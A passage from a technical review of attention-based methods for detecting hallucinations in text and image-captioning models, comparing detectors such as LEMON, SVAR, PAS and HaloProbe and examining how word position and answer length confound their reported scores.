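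Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested 16 open models of 135 million to 13 billion parameters on six datasets. The main test used six models and the three tasks of RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and business descriptions with hallucinated phrases marked. They trained LEMON on five models and tested it on the sixth, repeating this so that each model was held out once. LEMON's AUROC averaged 69.4% and ranged from 64.8% on Mistral-Nemo to 75.5% on Llama-2-13B. Word probabilities averaged 59.8% and Lookback Lens averaged 51.5%. Matching attention heads between models before applying Lookback Lens raised its average to 57.1%.

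They then applied the trained monitors, unchanged, to ten other models and two more question sets. LEMON averaged 67.7% and word probabilities 53.8%, although each model contributed only 53 to 100 test answers. On the sixth dataset, which covered jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to answer harmful requests), the version that mixes heads predicted jailbreak success with an AUROC of 65.0%, compared with 58.5% for a simple measure of attention to the system instructions.

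LEMON can score an answer while the model is still writing. In one test on Llama-2-13B, stopping answers at suspicious points cut the share of hallucinated content by more than 43%, while users still received 90% of the text on average. In a measurement on one example, monitoring added 6–8% to the running time. Extracting the attention weights and updating the graph of nodes and links took most of that time, and running LEMON's own network took the least.

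Most of this advantage disappears with a few labelled examples from the new model. With ten, an adapted LEMON beat Lookback Lens by 2.2 points, and with more, the two did about equally well. LEMON is therefore most useful for a new model whose mistakes nobody has labelled yet.

### Marking the unsupported words

A score for a whole answer can flag an error but not locate it. Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, try to mark the exact words that are wrong. For each generated token and each head, they measure how much attention the token receives from later ones, how evenly that attention is spread, and how widely the token itself attends. A small transformer then labels every token, taking its neighbours into account. In a summary about free entry to American national parks, the transformer marked the invented dates, "April 18-19 and 25-26",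 almost exactly.

The table gives F1 on RAGTruth with attention from Llama-3-8B. "Fine-tuned model" means the same Llama trained to point out hallucinations directly.

| Detector | Question answering | Business descriptions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, raw attention | 56.3 | 55.3 | 42.7 |
| Three features, weighted by vector length | 55.6 | 55.2 | 44.5 |
| Fine-tuned model | 59.7 | 50.4 | 41.6 |
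| Lookback Lens, windows | 20.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Lookback Lens got F1 scores of zero because it labelled nearly everything as supported, which it did because hallucinated tokens are rare. This lowers F1 but would not lower AUROC, so Lookback Lens may still rank words better than chance. Multiplying the attention weights by the lengths of the vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues proposed, helped only on summaries.

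Ogasa and Arase also reported results by type of error. In question answering, the version using raw attention found 74% of the tokens in plainly baseless additions but only 4% of those that plainly contradicted the source. In business descriptions, it found 65% of the plain contradictions. A reviewer using the detector to check a contract summary would want to know which kind of error it misses.

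### Length and position

A detector can score well by measuring something easier than hallucination, such as response length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length alone often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors. Longer responses were more likely to be wrong, partly because they have more chances to contain an error. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the hallucination rate for one model rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest.

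This objection applies to Lookback Lens on marked spans. The hallucinated examples were the phrases that GPT-4o picked out. The supported examples were everything before the first such phrase, everything after the last one, or a whole correct response, so they were probably much longer on average. Averages over many words vary less than averages over a few, and the lookback ratio can change with position. The classifier could have learned to use either pattern, and Chuang and colleagues did not compare it with a detector that used only length or position.

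The eight-token windows remove the difference in length. AUROC within a task stayed above 85%, so length can't fully explain that result. The fall to 66% across tasks is more worrying, although the windows are also harder to classify because many mix supported and unsupported words.

Another experiment by Chuang and colleagues gives better evidence against a pure position effect. They had the model generate eight continuations, each eight tokens long, kept the one that Lookback Lens scored highest, and repeated this until the summary was complete. The share of correct summaries on a second set of news articles rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. Choosing with hidden-state classifiers did not improve it. All eight candidates start at the same place and normally have the same length, so Lookback Lens must have detected something other than position, perhaps wording that stays close to the article.

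The later detectors partly correct for length or position, but none is compared with a baseline that uses only length or position. RAUQ divides by the number of words, and without this step its average score for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.413 to 0.198. Ogasa and Arase rescale attention because early tokens have more chances to receive it, but they also give their classifier each token's position. Removing the part of LEMON that receives position directly lowered AUROC only from 69.4% to 68.9%, but position could still affect the result because LEMON sums a node's links to earlier nodes, and later nodes can have more of them.

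Two studies of detectors that don't use attention show how to check whether a detector depends on answer length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides responses into four groups by length and reports AUROC within each, which stayed between 95.5% and 98.0%. In the longest tenth, with only 31 responses, it was 86.5%. *The First Token Knows* (2026) measures how its confidence score correlates with answer length after removing the effect of whether the answer was right. For Llama, the correlation shrank from −0.16 to −0.02 on one set of questions but only from −0.23 to −0.18 on another, so some dependence on length remained. Both checks need only the data already used to test an attention detector, and they matter more because position is a serious confounder in image captions.

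### Right answers and sourced answers

Even with perfect controls for length, these detectors would have learned to tell whether the supplied text supports a statement, not whether the statement came from that text. If a model answers "Berlin" from its training and a retrieved page happens to agree, the answer counts as supported, so a detector trained on such labels learns to accept it.

Several results suggest that the detectors mostly pick up signs of error. LEMON was trained on RAGTruth, where the model works from a supplied text, yet it did almost as well on the two question sets where models answer from memory, without a supplied text. In its ablations, LEMON without word probabilities did about as well (65.6%) as a similar network with only those probabilities (64.5%). The two together reached 69.4%, so attention adds information, but that information may be about how uncertain the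 model was.

Vazhentsev and colleagues found something similar when they trained Lookback Lens separately for each of ten datasets. Its best prediction rejection ratio was 0.718 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with no document to consult. It scored 0.279 on news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, the source of Chuang and colleagues' own summaries. Scores on different datasets aren't strictly comparable, but a detector of reliance on a document should not do so well where there is no document. When they trained it on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out, its average score fell from 0.495 to 0.166.

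RAUQ doesn't address where an answer came from, since it uses attention to the preceding word of the answer. Ogasa and Arase's features can't show this either. Models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 wrote the RAGTruth responses, and a different model then read the finished text to supply the attention weights. Those weights show how the second model processed the answer, and they leave out its attention to the source document. Using a second model allows the method to work on closed commercial models, but it provides no evidence about how those models produced their answers.

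The AUROC figures for Lookback Lens, RAUQ and LEMON come from labels of right and wrong. To train a detector of where an answer came from, researchers would need different labels. They could take only correct answers, change the relevant fact in the document and run the model again. If the answer changes to match, the original probably came from the document, and if it stays the same, the model probably relied on its training. A detector would be measuring origin if it could tell these two groups apart using only the original run's attention, at matched lengths and positions.

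## How is attention used to find false objects in image descriptions?

Errors are easier to label in image captions than in answers drawn from documents, because an object is either in the photograph or not. Most attention detectors for images look for objects that the caption mentions but the photograph doesn't contain, like the microwave on the bare counter. Their labels record only whether the object is there, so a lucky guess counts as correct, as it does in the text experiments.

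### How researchers label false objects

Most of the photographs come from COCO, where human annotators marked which of the 80 object classes, microwaves among them, appear in each picture. Researchers have a VLM describe each photograph and then apply CHAIR, a measure from 2018 that searches the caption for words naming one of these classes. An object word counts as real if its class is on the photograph's list and as hallucinated if it isn't. CHAIR then gives two rates:

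CHAIR-I = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR-S = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

If CHAIR recognises the stove, the sink and the microwave in the kitchen caption, the caption's CHAIR-I is one in three. On 500 COCO photographs, Jiang and colleagues found that 15.6% of the objects LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned were hallucinated, and 53.0% of the captions contained at least one hallucinated object. The second figure is higher because a detailed caption mentions several objects.

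To test a detector, researchers score each object word and compare the scores with these labels. If a word has several tokens, they usually score only the first token. Chen and colleagues also count only the first mention of each object. This changes the mix of examples because models repeat real objects more often than invented ones, as Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) show in *HaloProbe*.

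Matching words to a list causes labelling errors. CHAIR often counted "orange" as the fruit when it referred to the colour, so Chen and colleagues left that word out. A matcher that ignores context would also count "there is no microwave" as a mention of a microwave. If the annotators overlooked a small object, a caption that correctly names it gets a hallucination label. CHAIR also can't be used to check objects outside the 80 classes.

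Some researchers label the objects with a language model instead. In *Beyond the Global Scores*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o because CHAIR often missed words or matched too many. They prompted it to flag an object only if it was missing from both the COCO list and several captions written by people. The captions protect against gaps in the list, but a real object that no annotator mentioned still counts as false.

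### The amount of attention to the image

Jiang and colleagues suspected that a hallucination begins when too little information from the image reaches the position of the object word. To find out where this information moves, they studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31. Attention to the image stayed high from layer 5 to layer 26. They also applied the logit lens to the image tokens, which converts each token's intermediate hidden state into its highest-scoring words. These words had little to do with the corresponding image patches in layers 5 to 18, but matched them in layers 19 to 26.

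Jiang and colleagues concluded that the model gathers visual information in layers 5 to 18 and interprets it in layers 19 to 26. In one caption, the words for a real bus and car put much more attention on the image in layers 5 to 18 than the words for invented people and an invented fire hydrant did.

Their score, the summed visual attention ratio (SVAR), takes the image's share of attention in each head, averages it over the heads of a layer, and adds up the averages:

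SVAR = Σₗ (1/H) Σₕ VAR(l, h), for layers l = 5 to 18

Here H is the number of heads in a layer and VAR(l, h) is the total weight that head h in layer l puts on image tokens. With 14 layers, SVAR can range from 0 to 14, and a low value suggests a hallucination.

Take an invented model that has two heads per layer and uses only layers 5 to 7. The image might receive these shares:

| Layer | "stove", head 1 | "stove", head 2 | "microwave", head 1 | "microwave", head 2 |
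|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

For "stove", the layer averages are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25, so SVAR is 0.95. For "microwave", they are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, which gives 0.45. A detector with a threshold of 0.6 would flag the microwave and accept the stove.

Jiang and colleagues tested SVAR on captions of 2,000 COCO photographs, which contained 1,842 hallucinated and 4,397 real object tokens. SVAR's AUROC was about 74%, nearly 9 points above that of an earlier score based on looking for the object in the image tokens with the logit lens. Two later studies of the same model, each using 5,000 photographs, reported AUROCs of 81–82% for SVAR.

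A small neural network did much better when it received each head's share of attention to the image separately. It reached 90.2% using layers 5 to 18, 89.6% using layers 0 to 4, 87.3% using layers 19 to 26 and 84.3% using the last five layers. The information is therefore spread through the whole model, and averaging over heads loses much of it even in the layers that Jiang and colleagues consider most important.

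An intervention provides better evidence for their hypothesis. They raised the attention to image tokens in layers 5 to 18 while LLaVA-1.5-7B was generating captions, with the largest increases where many heads already attended strongly. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 53.0% to 25.0%, while an F1 score for how completely and correctly the captions named the objects barely changed (76.7 to 76.1). The same change in layers 19 to 26 didn't help. So attention to the image in the earlier layers affects how often the model hallucinates objects, but this doesn't mean that a low share of attention to the image identifies which particular word is false.

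### Attention to the model's own words

A low share of attention on the image does not show where the rest of the attention went. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues proposed that hallucinations arise when a model relies on its unfinished caption to guess what comes next, for example by adding a microwave after writing "kitchen" and "stove". They describe this as an alternative operating mode that the model might enter when the image is hard to interpret.

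Their Prelim Attention Score (PAS) is named after the preliminary output, meaning everything the model has written before the current word:

PAS = (1/H) Σₕ (total weight of head h on the earlier output)

They use only the first layer, and a high score suggests a hallucination. Suppose that layer has two heads with these invented weights:

| Word and head | Start token | Image | Instruction | Earlier output |
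|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stove", head 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "stove", head 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| "microwave", head 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| "microwave", head 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

PAS is (0.20 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.15 for "stove" and (0.50 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.40 for "microwave". If the first head shifted its 0.20 of attention from the image to the start token while processing "microwave", the image's share would drop but PAS would stay at 0.40. The two scores are related because the shares add up to 1, but they can give different results.

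Hoang-Xuan and colleagues tested three 7-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra, on COCO and on Pascal VOC, a similar collection with 20 object classes. They labelled the objects by string matching, as in CHAIR. The average AUROC was 85.0% for PAS and 80.3% for SVAR. Most of the difference came from Shikra, where PAS led by more than 12 points on both collections. SVAR did better on MiniGPT-4's captions of COCO photographs, scoring 88.0% against 85.6% for PAS. Sampling words at random instead of always taking the most probable one made little difference to PAS.

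Hoang-Xuan and colleagues also ran a direct test of origin by swapping the photograph for other images. It did worse than PAS, with its best version averaging 82.2%. They suggest that a few dozen substitute images give only a noisy estimate of what the model would predict without the photograph. PAS may also pick up signs of error unrelated to whether the model used the image, which would raise its score against the labels.

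Comparing attention to different kinds of tokens supports that second explanation. The table gives the average AUROC on COCO when the score is the attention to one kind of token. Higher attention to the earlier output counts as a sign of hallucination, as does lower attention to any other kind of token.

| Attention to | First layer only | All layers averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier output | 84.8% | 84.8% |
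| Instruction | 84.7% | 83.5% |
| Start token | 83.5% | 68.1% |
| Image | 82.1% | 78.7% |

In the first layer, attention to the instruction works as well for finding false objects as attention to the earlier output, although the instruction was the same for every photograph ("Please help me describe the image in detail"). Hoang-Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the softmax, which makes some shares of attention fall when others rise. That explanation is probably right, but it makes it hard to attribute the result to the earlier output in particular.

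The choice of the first layer also fits poorly with the idea of an operating mode. That layer computes its queries before any attention step has moved information between positions, so each query depends only on a single token and its place in the sequence. The weights can reflect how well that token matches the image tokens, but not what later layers do with the image.

PAS also no longer outperformed SVAR on average when Chen and colleagues tested both scores on six models, including the newer Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The average AUROC was 81.3% for SVAR and 81.2% for PAS. PAS was better on both sizes of LLaVA-1.5, and SVAR was better on the two newer models.

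### The shape of attention

SVAR would give the same score to a word whose attention falls on one object and a word whose attention is spread over the whole image. Nguyen and colleagues argue that only concentrated attention indicates a real object, because a real object occupies a particular region. In one of their examples, the attention for a real camera is concentrated on the camera, while the attention for an invented wristwatch is spread across the image. Attention sinks cause a similar problem because a few irrelevant patches can raise the image's total.

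Their Attention Dispersion Score turns this into a number for each layer:

1. Average the attention over all heads, which gives one weight for each patch of the image.
2. Keep the 10% of patches with the highest weights and join neighbouring ones into regions.
3. Discard very small regions, which are likely to be sinks, and add up the weights in the others. Call this total m.
4. Take the patches outside the top 10% and measure how evenly the attention is spread over them.

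The last step uses normalised entropy,

E = −Σₚ eₚ log eₚ / log N

where eₚ is a patch's share of the attention in this background and N is the number of patches in the whole image. E is 0 when a single patch has all the background attention and close to 1 when the attention is spread evenly. The score is then

dispersion = (1 − m) × E

Suppose the regions for "stove" hold 0.6 of the attention and the background has an entropy of 0.9. The dispersion is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the regions for "microwave" hold only 0.1 of the attention and the background entropy is 0.95, the dispersion is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, which suggests that the microwave is a hallucination.

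The filter for small regions could remove a real object that covers only one or two patches, such as a distant bird, along with the sinks. The score m also depends on the amount of attention as well as its shape. It grows whenever the image as a whole receives more attention, because the formula doesn't first rescale the weights to add up to 1 over the image.

Nguyen and colleagues combine dispersion with a second measure, patch alignment, which compares hidden states instead of attention weights. In each layer, they compute the cosine similarity between the word's hidden state and that of every image patch, then average the highest 5%. This average should be higher for a real television, which closely matches a few patches, than for an invented table. A classifier made of many small decision trees takes both measures from every layer as input.

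They trained it on captions of 3,600 COCO photographs and tested it on 400 more. Each cell in the table gives F1, then AUROC.

| Detector | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAR with a trained network | 0.76, 75% | 0.57, 68% | 0.80, 87% |
| Logit lens on image tokens | 0.79, 85% | 0.81, 89% | 0.82, 89% |
| Dispersion and alignment | 0.82, 88% | 0.84, 94% | 0.90, 94% |

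The often-quoted 90% is the F1 score on InternVL2.5-8B using both hidden states and attention. A simple linear classifier that used dispersion alone reached an F1 of 0.73–0.77.

SVAR may also be better than its scores in this table. In a supplementary experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained a network on SVAR's features alone and got an AUROC of 85.1% on LLaVA and 87.9% on Qwen, up from 75% and 68% in their main comparison. Adding dispersion and alignment raised these to 89.4% and 90.3%. Across the three models, these additions improved AUROC by 2 to 4 points, compared with a gain of 7 to 26 points in the table.

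The combined detector did much worse on short answers. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a car in this image?", where LLaVA-1.5-7B gave 3,339 right answers and 217 wrong ones. The detector's AUROC was 75%, and its F1 for wrong answers was 0.41. SVAR's AUROC was 37%, worse than guessing.

### Patterns across all heads

SVAR, PAS and the dispersion score all average over the heads of a layer before they score a word. In *VADE*, Prabhakaran, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that averaging loses the useful information, because only some heads track what is in the image and the rest add noise. They also point out that many words don't need the image. About 30–40% of the tokens with low attention to the image were items such as prepositions, suffixes and punctuation. A detector based on total attention to the image could easily flag these by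 mistake.

VADE keeps a separate record for each earlier image or text token. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, there are 576 image tokens, and each record holds 1,024 numbers, one for each head in each layer. A small transformer reads the sequence of records and outputs the probability that the current passage is hallucinated. The numbers are the dot products from which the softmax computes the attention weights. They worked better than the weights themselves, possibly because when "stove" becomes a better match, the bare counter's weight goes down but its dot product stays the same.

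The training data came from M-HalDetect, a set of detailed captions in which experts had marked each phrase as accurate or not. These labels cover more than missing objects, and they avoid CHAIR's string matching. The four models in the test read these captions instead of writing their own. The experiment therefore shows that a model's attention can reveal errors in text it reads, but it didn't test whether attention also reveals errors in text the model writes.

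The AUPRC for VADE was between 73.7% and 84.7%, where guessing would have scored 23.7%. Results for LLaVA-1.5-7B show where the improvement came from:

| What the detector uses | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Average attention to the image | 32.8% |
| Attention to the image in each head, with a trained classifier | 75.1% |
| The same, plus attention to text in each head | 77.5% |
| VADE's full record for every token | 81.5% |

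Replacing a plain average with a trained classifier that takes each head's attention as a separate input gives by far the largest gain. Keeping every earlier token separate adds only 4 more points. When Prabhakaran and colleagues limited VADE to the ten heads whose attention to the image varied most, its score fell to 63.2%.

VADE also held up fairly well on a second collection of captions, scoring 66.8–72.5%, compared with 25.2% for guessing. Classifiers trained on the last layer's hidden states fell to 44.2–52.4%, partly because the task changed to one where labels apply to whole sentences. They lost much less when trained on whole sentences.

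Prabhakaran and colleagues then used VADE on captions as the models wrote them. At each step, the model produced eight possible 20-token continuations and kept the one with the lowest hallucination score. With this method, 19.9% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 44.0% when the model took the most probable word each time. The captions named 50.2% of the real objects in the photographs, down from 53.1%, so naming fewer things can account for only a small part of the improvement.

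In *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that there is no single pattern of hallucination. For each head, they measure how it divides its attention among four sources: the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), the image, the user's text and the model's own output. They average these shares over correct words and call the result the head's faithful role. A word's deviation from that role is

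r = (current share − average share for correct words) / standard deviation for correct words

Suppose one head usually puts 0.50 of its attention on the image, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and another usually puts 0.10 there, with a standard deviation of 0.05. For "microwave", both put 0.30 on the image. The first head is then 2 standard deviations below its usual value and the second is 4 above. Both are large changes, but the average over the two heads is still 0.30, so a score like SVAR would not change.

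Wang and colleagues found such opposite movements in real models. Within a single model and task, more attention to the image went with hallucination in some heads and with correct words in others. They also grouped the hallucinated words in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions by how attention deviated from normal. One group had unusually low attention to the image, another had unusually high attention to the model's own output, and a third had unusually high attention to the image. A detector that looks only for low attention to the image would tend to miss the third group.

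Their detector converts the four shares into three log ratios, because the shares add up to 1 and only three are independent. It then measures the deviations and combines them in a logistic regression, which has 3,072 inputs for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Across six models and four benchmarks, the average AUROC was 93.2%. On the models' own COCO captions, with CHAIR-style labels, AUROC ranged from 92.9% to 97.0% and AUPRC from 73.7% to 85.4%. On M-HalDetect, where people had marked the errors, AUROC was lower, at 82.3–85.9%.

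The other two benchmarks, POPE and AMBER, raise the overall average but provide weaker evidence of how well the detector catches a model's actual mistakes. They consist of yes/no questions, and Wang and colleagues made each model process both "Yes" and "No" as the answer. One of the two is always false, whether or not the model would have chosen it. The detector worked equally well when they tested it on only the "Yes" answers or only the "No" answers, so it wasn't simply relying on the answer word.

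Comparing attention with its average for correct words improves detection only slightly. On LLaVA's COCO captions, a classifier using the average attention shares in each layer scored 82.7%, and keeping the heads separate raised this to 92.6%. Subtracting the average for correct words and dividing by the standard deviation didn't change the score, and taking logarithms of ratios raised it to 93.1%. Wang and colleagues accept that these steps mainly make the result easier to interpret. They also can't say whether the deviations cause a hallucination, result from it or reflect an attempt to correct it.

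The newest model they tested, Qwen3.5-9B, uses full attention in only 8 of its 32 layers, which gives an attention detector fewer heads to use. The detector still reached 96.0% on the model's captions with those 128 heads, though a detector that uses the heads' output vectors did slightly better, at 97.4%.

### A baseline that knows only the position

A classifier with hundreds or thousands of inputs can learn any pattern that helps it predict the labels, including a word's position in the caption. Hallucinated objects tend to appear later in captions, so a detector could score well without using any information about the image. Researchers can check for this by comparing the detector with a baseline that uses only the word's position.

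Nguyen and colleagues, Prabhakaran and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues don't report such a comparison. Wang and colleagues come closest. When they analyzed the deviations, they paired each hallucinated word with a real one at a similar position in the same caption, and the pattern across heads remained. But they didn't test how close a position baseline could come to their detector's 93.2%.

Chen and colleagues did run the baseline against SVAR and PAS, and found that both scores largely follow position.

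## Do these detectors read the image or only the position of a word?

A word's position in a caption can serve as a proxy for hallucination because objects mentioned later are more often hallucinated, and the model directs a smaller share of its attention to the image when generating later words.

*IKOD* (Yang, Cui et al., 2025) measured both effects in eight open VLMs of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using captions of 500 COCO photographs. The image's share of attention, averaged over all heads and layers, fell between the first and last twentieths of each caption by 53–80% in seven of the models and by 26% in InstructBLIP, which turns a photograph into only 32 tokens. Hallucinated objects came later than real ones in the same captions, by 5–22% of the caption's length. Average attention to the image was also lower for hallucinated objects, but only by 0.1–9.7%.

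Yang and colleagues attribute the fall in attention to the softmax, which divides each token's contribution by the sum of all contributions. Suppose the image tokens contribute 30 to that sum, and the start token and the instruction together contribute 20. The image's share is then 30/50, or 0.60. After the model writes 50 more tokens that contribute 1 each, the share is 30/100, or 0.30.

Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons why false objects appear late in a description. A model tends to describe large, obvious things first, and the small things it describes later are harder to recognise. It may also infer further objects from those it has already named.

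### How pooling reverses the order

Suppose a model's object words put these average shares of attention on the image (the numbers are invented):

| | Real objects | Hallucinated objects |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, early in the caption | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Attention, late in the caption | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Proportion of objects that come early | 80% | 20% |
| Attention, whole caption | 0.27 | 0.20 |

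The last row is a weighted average. For real objects it is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.27, and for hallucinated ones 0.2 × 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.17 = 0.20. In each part of the caption, words for hallucinated objects attend slightly more to the image than words for real ones. Over the whole caption they attend less, because most of them come late, where every word attends less to the image. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

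On these data, a detector that treats low attention as a sign of hallucination would beat chance only because of word position. If every word had exactly the average attention for its group, the detector would correctly rank 64% of the pairs of one hallucinated and one real word, all of them pairs in which the hallucinated word came late and the real one early. It would get the order wrong whenever both words came from the same part of the caption. A detector that used only whether a word came early or late would have an AUROC of 80%, counting ties as half.

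Zohrabi and colleagues (HaloProbe, ICML 2026) found the reversal in real captions. In LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of 5,000 COCO photographs, they averaged each object word's attention to its 20 most attended image patches over layers 5 to 18. Real objects had the higher average when all positions were pooled, but at most single positions hallucinated objects had the same average or a higher one. Jiang and colleagues also pooled all positions when they found that real objects receive more attention in these layers, so position could have produced much of the difference they saw.

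### Repeated mentions

Repetition, like position, is a hidden cause. Models tend to mention real objects more than once, and Zohrabi and colleagues found that a word attends more to the image when it names an object for the first time, even if the object isn't in the image.

Repeated mentions distort the comparison between real and hallucinated objects at a single position. Suppose that, at some point in the caption, the model puts 0.20 of its attention on the image when it first mentions an object and 0.14 when it mentions one again. If half of the real objects at that point are repeats and none of the hallucinated ones are, the average is 0.17 for real objects and 0.20 for hallucinated ones. The difference arises only because the hallucinated objects are all first mentions.

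When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared. The result therefore doesn't support the claim that hallucinated words attend less to the image, or the claim that they attend more. For this model and these layers, the average amount of attention carries little information about whether an object is real once position and repetition are held fixed.

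Other studies of total attention report similar results. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) found that layers 20 to 27 of the same model gave similar amounts of attention to the image for real and hallucinated objects. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026) found that attention to the image often stays high as a hallucination begins.

### Separating position from the internal signals

A detector that ignores position and repetition loses useful information, since late objects are more often false. If they are added as ordinary inputs, training may rely on them and make little use of the model's internal signals, because they are so easy to learn from. Most object words also name real objects, so a classifier that called every object real would be right about 84% of the time.

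HaloProbe therefore uses two classifiers. The main one receives the average and spread of attention to the 20 most attended patches for each of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 heads, both for the current word and for the next one. It also receives three measures of the model's confidence in the word, along with the word's position and repetition count. Zohrabi and colleagues balance its training data by repeating examples of the rarer class until half of the objects with any given position and repetition count are real. Position and repetition then can't predict the label by themselves, so the classifier has to learn from the attention and confidence measures.

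The second classifier is trained on the natural data and sees only position and repetition. Call the main classifier's probability that the object is real f, and the second one's g. On balanced data the odds are even before the internal signals come in, so

f / (1 − f) = how many times likelier these signals are for a real object than for a hallucinated one

Bayes' rule multiplies this ratio by the natural odds, g / (1 − g), which gives

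probability that the object is real = f·g / (f·g + (1 − f)(1 − g))

Suppose the internal signals for "microwave" give f = 0.3. If the word comes early, where 90% of objects are real, the estimated probability that the microwave is real is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 79%. If it comes late, where only half are real, the probability is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.35), or 30%. The same internal evidence leads to opposite verdicts, and the formula shows how much of each verdict comes from position.

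HaloProbe's AUROC was 93.5% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, 91.8% on Shikra and 93.6% on MiniGPT-4. To find out which inputs mattered, Zohrabi and colleagues replaced some of them with random noise on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Inputs that remain | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 93.5% |
| All except attention | 82.8% |
| All except the model's confidence | 92.9% |
| All except position and repetition | 92.1% |
| Only position and repetition | 81.7% |

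Attention in individual heads is informative, even though the overall average is not. But the 92.1% result doesn't show that the detector works without position information. Attention to the image falls as the caption grows, so a classifier given thousands of attention measurements could estimate a word's position from them.

A test on data balanced by position deals with this problem better. If real and hallucinated objects are equally common at every position, a classifier can't use position alone to tell them apart. The main classifier's AUROC fell from 92.3% to 87.7% on such data, so position accounts for some of its success, but most of the signal remains. Repetition may still have contributed, because this test balanced only position.

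Balanced training itself hardly changed how well the classifier ranked words. A version trained on the natural data reached 87.6% on the same test. Balanced training did raise the accuracy of the classifier's yes-or-no decisions, from 72.5% to 77.6%.

Zohrabi and colleagues then made position misleading by selecting hallucinated objects from positions 10–30 and real ones from positions 110–130, the reverse of the usual order. HaloProbe classified 62.3% of these correctly, compared with 52.7% for a classifier trained in the ordinary way and 50% for guessing. The correction helps, but a false object near the start of a caption is still hard to catch.

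Position and repetition also mattered more than head-level attention when Zohrabi and colleagues used HaloProbe to clean up captions. They either had GPT-5 delete the objects that HaloProbe flagged or used HaloProbe's scores to choose between candidate continuations. On average across three such set-ups, 19.4% of LLaVA-1.5's captions still contained a hallucinated object, down from slightly over half. The figure was 22.0% without head-level attention and 36.1% without position and repetition. The table shows the opposite order, possibly because AUROC depends only on ranking, while deleting objects also requires a good threshold.

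### A detector that only counts words

Chen and colleagues at Princeton published the most thorough test of the position problem in October 2026. Their baseline scores each object word by its token position in the caption and uses neither the photograph nor the meaning of the text. They compared this baseline with seven detectors that need no training, on six VLMs and 5,000 COCO photographs. Because they scored only the first mention of each object, repeated mentions can't explain their results.

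Two of the detectors were SVAR, which adds up attention to the image, and PAS, which adds up attention to the caption so far. The table gives AUROC.

| Model | Position | SVAR | PAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.4% | 81.1% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 83.2% | 81.4% | 83.4% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 88.5% | 88.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.9% | 79.3% | 77.1% |
| InternVL2-8B | 77.0% | 81.0% | 78.8% |
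| Gemma-4-E4B | 72.2% | 76.2% | 74.9% |
| Average | 79.7% | 81.3% | 81.2% |

On average, reading the attention weights improved on counting tokens by less than 2 points. Dividing position by the caption's length raised the baseline to 80.5%, though a live monitor couldn't do this before the caption was finished. The gap was wider in average precision, where position scored 45.5%, PAS 48.7% and SVAR 50.4%, compared with 21.4% for guessing.

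The results differed between models, which the averages don't show. SVAR did worse than word position on both sizes of LLaVA-1.5, the model family on which Jiang and colleagues developed it, but 4 to 5 points better on Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4.

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with other prompts, with random sampling and with a second collection of photographs. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 remove words that CHAIR had wrongly treated as objects, such as "phone" in "phone number". This removed 10–15% of the object words for some models, but the pattern stayed the same.

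### Removing the earlier sentences

Two detectors can perform equally well for different reasons, so similar AUROCs don't prove that SVAR and PAS depend on position. Chen and colleagues tested for this dependence by editing the captions. For objects mentioned in the fifth sentence or later, they deleted all the complete sentences before the object, which moved it near the start of the text, and computed the scores again.

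Deleting sentences also removes their content, which might also affect the score. In a second version, Chen and colleagues replaced each earlier sentence with a generic one of similar length, such as a remark that the composition is balanced. This removes most of the content but keeps the mention of the object at about the same position. A score that depends only on position should fall after the deletion and stay the same after the replacement.

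SVAR and PAS behaved almost exactly like this on LLaVA-1.5-13B. Position accounted for about 93% of the drop in hallucination score from deleting the sentences for SVAR and 98% for PAS, compared with 67% and 20% for two detectors that compare hidden states. For example, if deleting the sentences lowers a score by 1 and replacing them lowers it by 0.07, position accounts for the other 0.93, or 93% of the drop.

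These percentages describe how the scores change when sentences are deleted. They don't mean that 93% of SVAR's ability to find hallucinations comes from position. "Position" here also includes the amount of text competing for attention, because deleting sentences changes both.

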